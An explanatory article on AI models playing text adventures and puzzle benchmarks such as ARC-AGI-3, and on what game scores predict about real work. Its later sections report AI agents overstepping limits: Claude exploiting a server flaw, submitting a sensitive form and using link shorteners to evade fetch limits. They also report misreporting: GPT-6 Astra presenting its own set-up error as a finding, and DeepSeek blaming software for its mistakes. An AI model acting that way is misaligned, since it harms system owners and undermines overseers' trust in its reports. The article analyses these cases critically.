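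| Game | Points available | Longest wait for points in the solution | GPT-3.5 alone | Best trained program | GPT-3.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zork I | 350 | 51 steps | 0 | 45.2 | 48.7 |
| Deephome | 300 | 53 steps | 1 | 35 | 67 |
| Ludicorp | 150 | 45 steps | 4 | 23.8 | 19.7 |
| Pentari | 70 | 16 steps | 5 | 68 | 70 |
| Detective | 360 | 5 steps | 30 | 338 | 346.7 |
| Library | 30 | 6 steps | 6 | 22.3 | 21 |
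| Balances | 50 | 54 steps | 10 | 11.9 | 10 |
| Temple | 35 | 46 steps | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ztuu | 100 | 14 steps | 0 | 21.6 | 23.7 |

The search outscored GPT-3.5 alone in seven of the nine games and outscored every trained program in five. It came closest to the maximum in *Pentari*, *Detective* and *Library*, where points come often. In each of the five games with a wait of 45 steps or more for a reward, it got less than a quarter of the points. The depth limit probably explains much of this. If the next reward is 50 steps away, no attempt reaches it, and the search has no basis for choosing one command over another. *Ztuu* is an exception, perhaps because it offers about 34 working commands at a typical step, twice as many as *Zork*.

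GPT-3.5 contributed less than it appears from the table. When Shi and colleagues removed the advice from past deaths, the Zork score fell to 38.3. When they also fixed the search depth and showed GPT-3.5 only the current situation, without the previous step, it fell to 31.7. An older search program without a language model averaged 31.9 in its first round, before it had learned anything from its searches. So most of the rise from 0 to 49 in Zork came from the search, and GPT-3.5's common sense made no visible difference until it had some memory.

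Even in the full version, GPT-3.5 received only the previous observation, the last command, the current observation and up to three pieces of advice. It could not use a clue from much earlier in the game. Shi and colleagues name this as a limitation.

### Why the game has to rewind

This method works only in a game that the program can save and reload, because every attempt has to start from the same situation. Otherwise, the program would have to predict what each command would do. The search would need ten or more correct predictions in a row, and GPT-4 got about 60 percent of such predictions right in the 2024 simulator test.

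In TextQuests, steps that a model undid still counted toward its limit, but MC-DML's trial attempts did not count toward the player's. A typical situation in Zork has 16 working commands, for which MC-DML makes 800 attempts of at least ten steps each, unless the player dies sooner. That is roughly 8,000 trial commands for each real one. Over 200 real commands, it would be about 1.6 million, as many as DRRN needed for all its training on a game.

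MC-DML needs no training, as Shi and colleagues stress, but it plays a comparable amount to DRRN in training. Once trained, DRRN can choose commands without further trials, whereas MC-DML has to search again in every new situation. MC-DML's score of 48.7 shows what GPT-3.5 can reach with almost unlimited retries, so it can't be compared with the score of a person who plays once.

### ARC-AGI-3, a test without words

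The clearest evidence about memory comes from ARC-AGI-3, which the same model has played with two kinds of memory. ARC-AGI-3 is not a text adventure and has no story, parser or written descriptions, but like the other tests, it requires a model to explore an unfamiliar world over many steps.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, describes each game as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to teach the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

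People see the grid as a picture, but models receive it as text, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Each grid has 4,096 cells, and each cell takes at least one character. The model replies with the name of an action. To click on a cell, it also gives two coordinates from 0 to 63, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*.

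The score depends on how many actions the model needs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among first-time players who finished it. The model's score for the level is then

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent. A level can count for at most 115 percent, so one lucky shortcut can't make up for many failures. Thinking doesn't count as an action. Later levels weigh more: level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Here is an invented game in which the baseline is ten actions for every level:

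| Level | Model's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | Not finished | 0% | 5 |

The game score is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 + 0) / 15, or 31.7 percent, and the final score is the average over all games.

A score of 100 percent is well above what most people would get. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level, and ARC Prize accepted games that only two of ten testers had finished. OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

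### Notes or a fuller memory

When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best models scored less than 1 percent. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. OpenAI investigated and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. That limit leaves room for at most 42 grids, while one level of a public game takes a person about 50 actions.

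OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other compacts old text instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote only a sixth as many tokens because it no longer had to work out the game again at every step. (ARC Prize first described the public games as easier than the private ones and now describes them as harder, so the 38.3 percent isn't comparable with scores on the private games.)

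For GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize used two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the features that each company has built for managing long sessions. In Astra's case, it preserved the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that the testers couldn't read, and compacted long histories. Astra played the 55 games of the semi-private set, which ARC Prize doesn't publish, at six levels of reasoning effort:

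| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

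Reasoning effort strongly affected the score with the Standard harness but hardly affected it with the adapter. ARC Prize bases each result on a single run, so the differences of a point or two within the adapter column mean little.

Astra took careful notes. In one game it recorded its position as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and in another it listed the coordinates of every control. But a model that relies on notes has to choose what to write down before it knows what will matter. With a fuller record, it can go back to an observation that seemed unimportant at the time.

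In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. The prompt tells the model that its whole reply carries over to the next turn, so a model that can't reason privately may reason in its reply, which the harness keeps. With no reasoning, the adapter should have had little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet Astra scored 96.7 percent with it. Keeping and compacting the rest of the history may therefore have helped as much as preserving the reasoning. Neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI gives a score for either change alone.

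With the adapter, at the highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they won. This suggests that Astra's score of 62.7 percent in the Standard harness mostly reflects levels it never worked out, but a model that finished every level with 26 percent more actions than the baseline would get the same score.

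Other companies' models caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent in November, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7, without labelling the harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got its perfect score with an adapter and gives several results for the Standard harness:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
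| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable's score of 97.7 percent presumably also comes from an adapter, because it is so far above the model's Standard score. With adapters, the four models score within 2.5 points of one another, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. In the Standard harness, their scores span 31 points, and Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11.

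An alternative to notes and compaction is to keep the complete history and let the model search it with code. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place for papers in the 2026 ARC Prize competition with this method.

### Fifteen cents a run

Better memory also made Astra cheaper to run. In the games it solved with both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens with the adapter and finished almost four times as fast. But even the cheapest run cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. The best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

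The ARC-AGI-3 score does not account for cost. A series of tests on the blog Entropic Thoughts shows how including cost can affect a score. The first, *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures*, counted achievements near the start of a game, such as getting out of bed or unlocking the car in *9:05*. A script recognised each achievement by a phrase in the game's reply and stopped play after 40 steps. The models did not know what the achievements were.

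Some games are harder than others, so the test adjusted for difficulty with a linear regression, which treats each result as a sum:

score = baseline + effect of the model + effect of the game

The ranking uses a regression to adjust scores for the difficulty of each game, with GPT-5 Chat playing *9:05* as the baseline. A score of 40 percent in *Lockout*, a hard game, therefore counts for more than 40 percent in *Dreamhold*. In the first round, every model played the same four games, so the adjustment couldn't change their order. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 52.25 percent and GPT-5 Chat 43.5 percent, and the difference of 8.75 points, rounded, is the +0.09 that the ranking gives Sonnet. The adjustment would matter if some models had played only the easier games.

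After three more games, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash tied for first at +0.02. Luck could easily hide a real difference between them. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played *9:05* six times, it scored between 53 and 86 percent, and in *So Far* it scored between 0 and 71. The test listed Sonnet at $15 per million output tokens and Flash at $0.70, even though their scores were tied.

In December 2025, Entropic Thoughts' *Updated LLM Benchmark (Gemini 3 Flash)* replaced the step limit with a budget of $0.15 per run and tested models on nine adventures. An invented example shows how such a change can reverse a ranking:

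| | Expensive model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per step | 1 cent | 0.1 cents |
| Steps per achievement | 8 | 20 |
| Achievements in 40 steps | 5 | 2 |
| Steps for $0.15 | 15 | 150 |
| Achievements for $0.15 | 1 | 7 |

In the actual results, two cheap models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, scored highest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a successor to one of the earlier leaders, scored lower because it was too expensive and wordy to get far within the budget. The games had also changed, so the budget may not explain the whole drop. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 make a cleaner comparison because both were in the December test. GPT-5.2 cost 30 percent more, but its greater ability roughly made up for that. It scored 0.231 and GPT-5 scored 0.237, on a scale from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best.

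The invented example exaggerates the advantage of a cheap model, because later achievements are harder to get. When Entropic Thoughts doubled and halved Gemini 3 Flash's budget, each doubling added about the same number of achievements. Going from 40 to 80 steps would help about as much as going from 80 to 160. Price explains only part of Gemini 3 Flash's success, since it also did better than most other models would be expected to with the same number of steps. Grok 4.1 Fast needed many more steps to get its result.

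The budget was approximate because the harness limited the number of words, scaling the limit by each model's price per token. The average run actually cost about $0.20. Grok 4.1 Fast uses many long words, which take more tokens, so it got a somewhat larger budget than intended.

A spending limit also affects how much a model can remember. The prompt in these tests contains the game's latest reply, the model's reasoning from the previous step, and questions about its goals and unsolved puzzles. It leaves out the rest of the history, so the cost per step stays steady instead of rising as the game goes on. The models therefore depend on what they write down from step to step, much as in the Standard harness of ARC-AGI-3. Entropic Thoughts suggests that Grok did well partly because it writes compactly and keeps track of what is going on.

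These rankings go out of date quickly, because a price cut can change them as much as a new model can. The December results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### What a harness should include

ARC Prize originally refused to put any special harness on its official leaderboard, and it had good evidence for this decision. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without a harness and 97.1 percent with one. In another game, it scored 0 percent with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such a harness can contain a person's strategy for particular games, in which case the score partly measures that person's work. The 97.1 percent score also shows that a model can read the grids as text well enough to win.

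OpenAI's settings contain no advice about the games. A harness that deletes the model's reasoning isn't neutral, because OpenAI trains its models to work with that reasoning available. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that a standard set-up without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. According to Noqta, François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, would exclude harnesses built to solve the benchmark but allow general settings that every customer can use.

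Chollet's distinction is sensible, because general settings can help with tasks that nobody has prepared for. It is harder to apply when a model builds its own tools. In a third set-up, Astra could run code. For a maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against the game. The harness supplied no strategy, but ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no such help.

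Each kind of test suits a different question:

| Question | Set-up | Who came first |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do with little help? | The same minimal harness for all | Claude Fable 5.2, 81.2% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| How well does it work with its usual software? | Each company's own memory features | GPT-6.2 Astra, 100% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| How much does a fixed sum buy? | The same budget for all | Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, in December 2025 |

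Every harness affects a model's score. Even the minimal one controls what the model sees, and it favours models that write good notes. Tests with the usual software are closest to what customers get, but a company could lead them because its compaction is better. Adding a tool doesn't necessarily raise a score, as the maps in zork-bench showed.

Progress can't be measured by comparing scores from different set-ups. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although Astra had the adapter and Sol did not. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, still a very large gain for two models released less than two months apart.

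## What game scores say about agents doing other work

A model that plays text games better than other models usually does better at other tasks too, but its game score is a poor guide to how much other work it can do. In early 2026, a model that did badly at *Zork I* was completing software tasks that take a skilled person hours. In November, a model with a perfect score in a set of puzzle games produced work that its testers would not have accepted from their own staff.

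### The case for games and the case against

An agent looking for a fault in a company's booking software may need hundreds of actions. It can't see the whole system at once, so it has to open files one by one and remember what was in them. Most of its actions bring no sign that it is getting closer, and if it changes the wrong setting, it has to notice and repair the damage. A player in *Zork I* faces the same kinds of difficulty, and a game is much easier to set up and score than a test in a real company.

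Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026) argue in *lmgame-Bench* that video games require the perception, memory, reasoning and long-range planning that people expect of modern models. Epoch AI makes a narrower claim about the board game it uses, Earthborne Rangers, calling it a proxy for the ability to "learn on the job".

There are several objections to using game scores to predict how well agents will do other work. Adventure games have their own conventions. Experienced players assume that every odd object has a use and every puzzle has a solution, whereas a fault in booking software may lie in another company's system. Parsers cause failures that have little to do with the task, such as the missing ">" that ended many of the household episodes in 2025. Tests often ban notes, maps and code, which any worker would use. Agents can retry a game with almost no consequences. A game's designer sets the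 goal, while a worker often has to decide what is worth doing and when it is good enough.

A low score may understate a model's ability because parser quirks and banned tools make a game harder than comparable work, but a high score may overstate it because easy retries and a fixed goal make the game simpler.

### Six games compared with twenty other tests

Hu and colleagues had 13 models play six popular games. Five are puzzle or action games, such as *Tetris* and *Super Mario Bros.* The sixth, *Ace Attorney*, is closest to a text adventure. In it, the player is a defence lawyer who questions witnesses and presents evidence that contradicts them.

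Their preprint, *lmgame-Bench* (2025), describes how they compared game results with 20 established tests of mathematics, coding, language and other abilities. For this they used only eight of the models. They ranked the models on each game and each test and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

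They also tried to predict how the models would rank in each game from their scores in five areas: language, physics, visual understanding, mathematics and coding. The last column gives the correlation between the predictions and the actual results.

| Game | Tests with similar rankings | Fit of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | Mathematics, coding | 0.930 |
| Candy Crush | Coding | 0.864 |
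| Ace Attorney | Language | 0.853 |
| Tetris | Pattern puzzles | 0.825 |
| Super Mario Bros | Left out because scores varied too much | 0.295 |
| 2048 (merging numbered tiles) | Pattern puzzles | 0.248 |

The pattern is plausible, since a game full of testimony should favour models that are good with language, but eight models are too few to establish much. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.8 among eight models is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.96. Comparing five games with 20 tests also produces 100 correlations, and about five would pass the usual threshold for significance even if the games and tests were unrelated.

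The predictions are weaker still. Each one fits six numbers, a weight for each of the five areas and a constant, apparently to the same eight models. If random numbers replaced the area scores, an ordinary fit of this kind would on average account for 5/7 of the variation, or a correlation of about 0.85. The correlations for four of the games are close to that or slightly above it. The published weights are all zero or positive, so the researchers may have ruled out negative ones, which makes it harder to fit noise. Even so, the high values in the table don't prove that the five areas explain the game scores.

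Any two tests will also tend to agree if some models are better at nearly everything. OpenAI's o3 and o1 did best overall in the games, and both were among the eight models. The harness used o3 to write lessons for every model from earlier moves, and to describe the screen in Super Mario Bros and Ace Attorney, so each model's score partly depends on o3.

Among models that can process images, 40 percent of runs without that harness did no better than random play, which would have left little to compare. With the harness, 86.7 percent of runs beat random play. Memory of the script could also have affected scores on Ace Attorney. Models whose output resembled fans' transcripts of the game tended to score higher, until the researchers masked names, paraphrased the text and required explicit reasoning.

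### Training on one game

Hu and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simplified versions of Sokoban and Tetris, then tested it on other tasks. Any change after training is much easier to attribute to the game than a difference between two companies' models. The scores are percentages.

| Task | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
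| Sokoban, small board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one type of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Stacking blocks, described in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Stacking blocks, shown in two dimensions | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| Shopping on a simulated website | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| School mathematics, one attempt | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Training on Sokoban more than tripled the model's score for stacking blocks in two dimensions but did not improve its score on the same kind of puzzle in words. The model may have become better at reading grids rather than at planning in general. The shopping result is the most relevant to agents because the task takes several steps and doesn't involve grids. But the shopping score started very low, and the model may just have become used to acting over several turns. Hu and colleagues report that the training didn't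 transfer to mathematics or database queries, and the score for queries in the table fell.

### A poor Zork player that could write software

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The tasks come mainly from software engineering and research. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 170 to 729. The original GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes.

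Claude Opus 4.5, which could often complete five hours of a programmer's work, was also the best player in Gerrits's test of the 1980 game Zork, where it scored about 75 of the 350 points. METR's January update has no figure for GPT-5.2, which came last in the Zork test, so the comparison rests on one model.

Some of this mismatch is due to length. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's earlier estimates for the model, which were 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50 percent success rate but only 27 minutes for 80 percent. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes about 3.4 doublings, and over that range the odds of success fall from 4 to 1 to even. If each doubling cuts the odds by the same factor, that factor is

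(1/4)^(1/3.4) ≈ 0.67

Infocom's games can take people more than 30 hours, which is another 2.6 doublings in length. Claude's odds of success would then be 0.67^2.6, or about 0.35 to 1. That is a success rate of roughly 26 percent, even if the games were otherwise just like programming. The estimate extrapolates a long way, because METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had measured how long people take for only five of them.

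Differences in test conditions probably account for much of the rest. METR's agents can use tools, while Gerrits told the models to reply with only a command and ended the game at the first death. Code also gives more useful feedback than a game, because a programmer can run it and read the error. When METR revised its tasks, it also reworded or removed some that had confusing descriptions, whereas adventure games confuse the player on purpose.

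### How well a general index predicts a game score

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one number. Epoch AI plots each model's score in Earthborne Rangers against this index and draws a line showing the score the index predicts. A model above the line plays better than its general ability would suggest. Epoch AI doesn't publish a measure of how closely the models follow the line, so it is unclear how well the index predicts game scores. The index is also unlikely to predict specific strategies, such as GPT-6 Astra's exploitation of the game's one overpowered card.

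Aigazine's *Epoch data shows Gemini 3 Pro leads with 4.9-hour time horizon* gives an R² of 0.92 for the fit between the index and METR's time horizons, which means that the index accounts for 92 percent of the variation between models. Yet it predicted 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, about half of what METR measured. Horizons range from minutes to hours, so an error by a factor of two is small enough that the index can still be good for ranking many models, but it can mislead someone who wants to know about one.

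A single score doesn't show where a model is strong or weak. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. If the ranking of two models can change from one kind of technical work to another, it could easily change between a game and other work too.

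### A perfect game score and work that failed

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, when it ran with OpenAI's own memory features. That month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither it nor five other models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks from their daily work. The six models included the two that lead Epoch AI's general index.

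*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in October and explains the scoring. Graders score the work against the requirements they would apply to an employee's, and only a score of 100 percent means Epoch AI could hand the task over. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each averaged 65 percent. They may have met the easier requirements, and a person still has to find and fix what is wrong, so the score doesn't show that they were 65 percent of the way to doing the job.

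Puzzle games don't test whether an agent checks its work when nothing forces it to. In ARC-AGI-3, a player with a wrong idea about the rules soon finds that the level won't end. GPT-6 Astra got no such correction when it ran a small experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. To catch the mistake, it would have had to think of checking its own set-up.

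The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that require judgement. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style and shown many examples, but it produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. There is no fixed rule for when a chart is too crowded. The goals in ARC-AGI-3 are also unstated, but each level has a definite one, and the game shows when the player has reached it.

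The real-work result also slightly understates models' abilities, because removing tasks they can do tends to leave the ones they fail. Epoch AI removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

### A week of games on real computers

Most tests of models in games use a harness that delivers every reply from the game and carries out every command from the model. In the AI Village, a project in which AI agents share a chat room and pursue a new goal together, the agents have to operate a computer themselves. AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) describes four days in June when the agents tried to win the hardest games they could. The organisers banned code and solvers because some agents had used programs to solve games the week before. The agents had to choose a game, find it,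 work its controls from screenshots and decide when to give up. DeepSeek, which couldn't see images, looked for games it could play through text.

Many of the problems came from outside the games. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly a whole day to a frozen computer and kept posting the same call for help until an administrator came. DeepSeek wrote elaborate advice for the other agents but played so rarely that it received six automatic reminders to act. It also attributed its own errors to software. In *Hunt the Wumpus*, a cave game in which the player shoots arrows into nearby rooms, it attributed missed shots to a bug when it had entered the wrong room number.

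Such excuses were sometimes right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent nine sessions on the Infocom game *Enchanter* before finding what appeared to be a real bug, which made a character always walk north, whatever the player told him to do. It then moved on to another game. On a real computer, an agent has to work out whether the fault lies with the machine, the program or its own input, whereas a test harness normally removes the first two possibilities.

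The agents also chose their games badly. GPT-5.1 spent all four days looking for the stairs down from the first level of *Hack*, a dungeon game, and never found them. Claude Haiku 4.5 won more than 13 times, but mostly at Hangman and arithmetic, which fits the word "beat" in its goal better than the word "hardest". Giving every model the same game removes both kinds of bad decision.

The week also produced better play than many formal tests. Claude Opus 4.6 began with *Suspended*, a very hard Infocom game, but soon switched to other games and won 12 of them. According to the account, it earned all 400 points in *Infidel* and all 350 in *Colossal Cave Adventure*. In TALES, where it had 100 steps per game and could not choose which games to play, the same model averaged 16.2 percent of the points in games of this kind. It may have remembered parts of the solutions, since both games are decades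 old. The account is a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and warns that it may contain errors, so the exact scores are less certain than the general picture.

Newer models are better at using computers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes per task.

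### When trying everything is the wrong approach

Designers of adventure games nearly always intend players to get past a locked gate, so trying every key, window and drainpipe is good play. In TextQuests, a model can also undo a bad move by restoring an earlier step. On a real website, a barrier may mean that the visitor should stop, and the visitor can't go back to an earlier step to undo sending a form.

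Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four ways in which Claude went too far on real systems:

| What Claude did | A similar move in an adventure game |
|---|---|
| Used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Finding a loose panel in a wall |
| Submitted a sensitive form that it should not have sent | Pressing a button to see what it does |
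| Got around a token or fee that protected data | Slipping past a guard who wants a coin |
| Used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching pages | Taking a side passage past a blocked door |

The comparisons in the second column are illustrations and don't come from Anthropic. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effect in the real world.

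*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, describes four kinds of unintended behaviour during evaluations of Claude. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude couldn't finish a task in the way it had been told to, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The cases described in detail arose during ordinary tasks such as searching the web, filling in forms and collecting data. Anthropic thinks that clearer statements of what was allowed might have prevented some of them, but adds that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations while it checked its security and monitoring.

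Game tests strongly reward persistence. A model that gives up at the first locked door scores badly on game progress, while one that tries 20 ways through loses only steps. Game scores therefore can't distinguish a model that stops when it should from one that never stops. The harm score in TextQuests comes closest to doing so, but no game in the set rewards a player for leaving a locked-door puzzle unsolved because the door belongs to someone else. Testing whether a model stops when it should would require a game without restores, in which some barriers are puzzles, others are real prohibitions, and the player can ask which is which.

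Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems from a cybersecurity test that was meant to be closed, because another organisation had set up the test environment wrongly. In such a case, a model that treats everything it meets as part of the game could do real damage.

### From a game to other work

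A failure in a game is weak evidence that a model can't do other work. Claude Opus 4.5 failed at Zork but succeeded at long software tasks, and game scores have risen sharply when researchers changed only the memory. A failure is more informative if it persists under several harnesses and if people given the same conditions avoid it. Particular mistakes may also carry over to other work better than total scores do. In a cave game, DeepSeek blamed a bug for its own wrong room number, and in research, GPT-6 Astra blamed other models for a limit that it had set itself. Two examples from different models prove little, but counting how often agents misidentify the cause of a failure, both in games and in work, would test the proxy argument more directly than comparing scores.

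A success gives firmer evidence, though only about tasks with similar demands. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score shows that it can work out unfamiliar rules by experiment when it has a good record of its actions. That should help it use an unfamiliar program whose buttons have visible effects, but it gives much less reason to trust the model's choice of research question. Claude Opus 4.6 got every point in two of the generated text worlds in TALES, where it cooked meals and put away household objects. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the same model completed only 4.17 percent of freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional.

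Trends raise a separate difficulty, because two abilities can improve in the same order but at very different speeds. Five models have both a METR time horizon and a score on the Jericho games in TALES, the ones written for people:

| Model | Time horizon | Share of Jericho points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 5.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 13.0% |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 15.7% |
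| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 17.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 16.8% |

The game and software rankings of the five models differ only in the order of the last two, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. Only five of the 120 possible orders would agree at least this well, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But newer models tend to be better at most things, which would produce the same agreement without any special link between games and software.

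The two measures differ much more in the size of their gains. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon grew 64-fold, while the Jericho score tripled. From o3 onwards, the horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 and the Jericho score barely changed. Someone who judged progress by these games in 2025 would have concluded that agents had stalled. But the Jericho score is a share of points and can't exceed 100 percent, while a time horizon has no maximum, and TALES also stops every game after 100 steps.

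Trends can also overstate how much models have improved if the harness, the software around the model, has improved too. The best result on the freelance projects rose from 2.5 percent at the test's release to 15.8 percent with Claude Fable 5, but the newer models also had stronger harnesses, which may account for some of the rise.

Even within software, the trend depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its collection in January, its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although about two-thirds of the tasks carried over from the old version. The change was partly due to a slightly different set of models. Time horizons would grow 4.6-fold in a year at the old rate and 6.9-fold at the new one.
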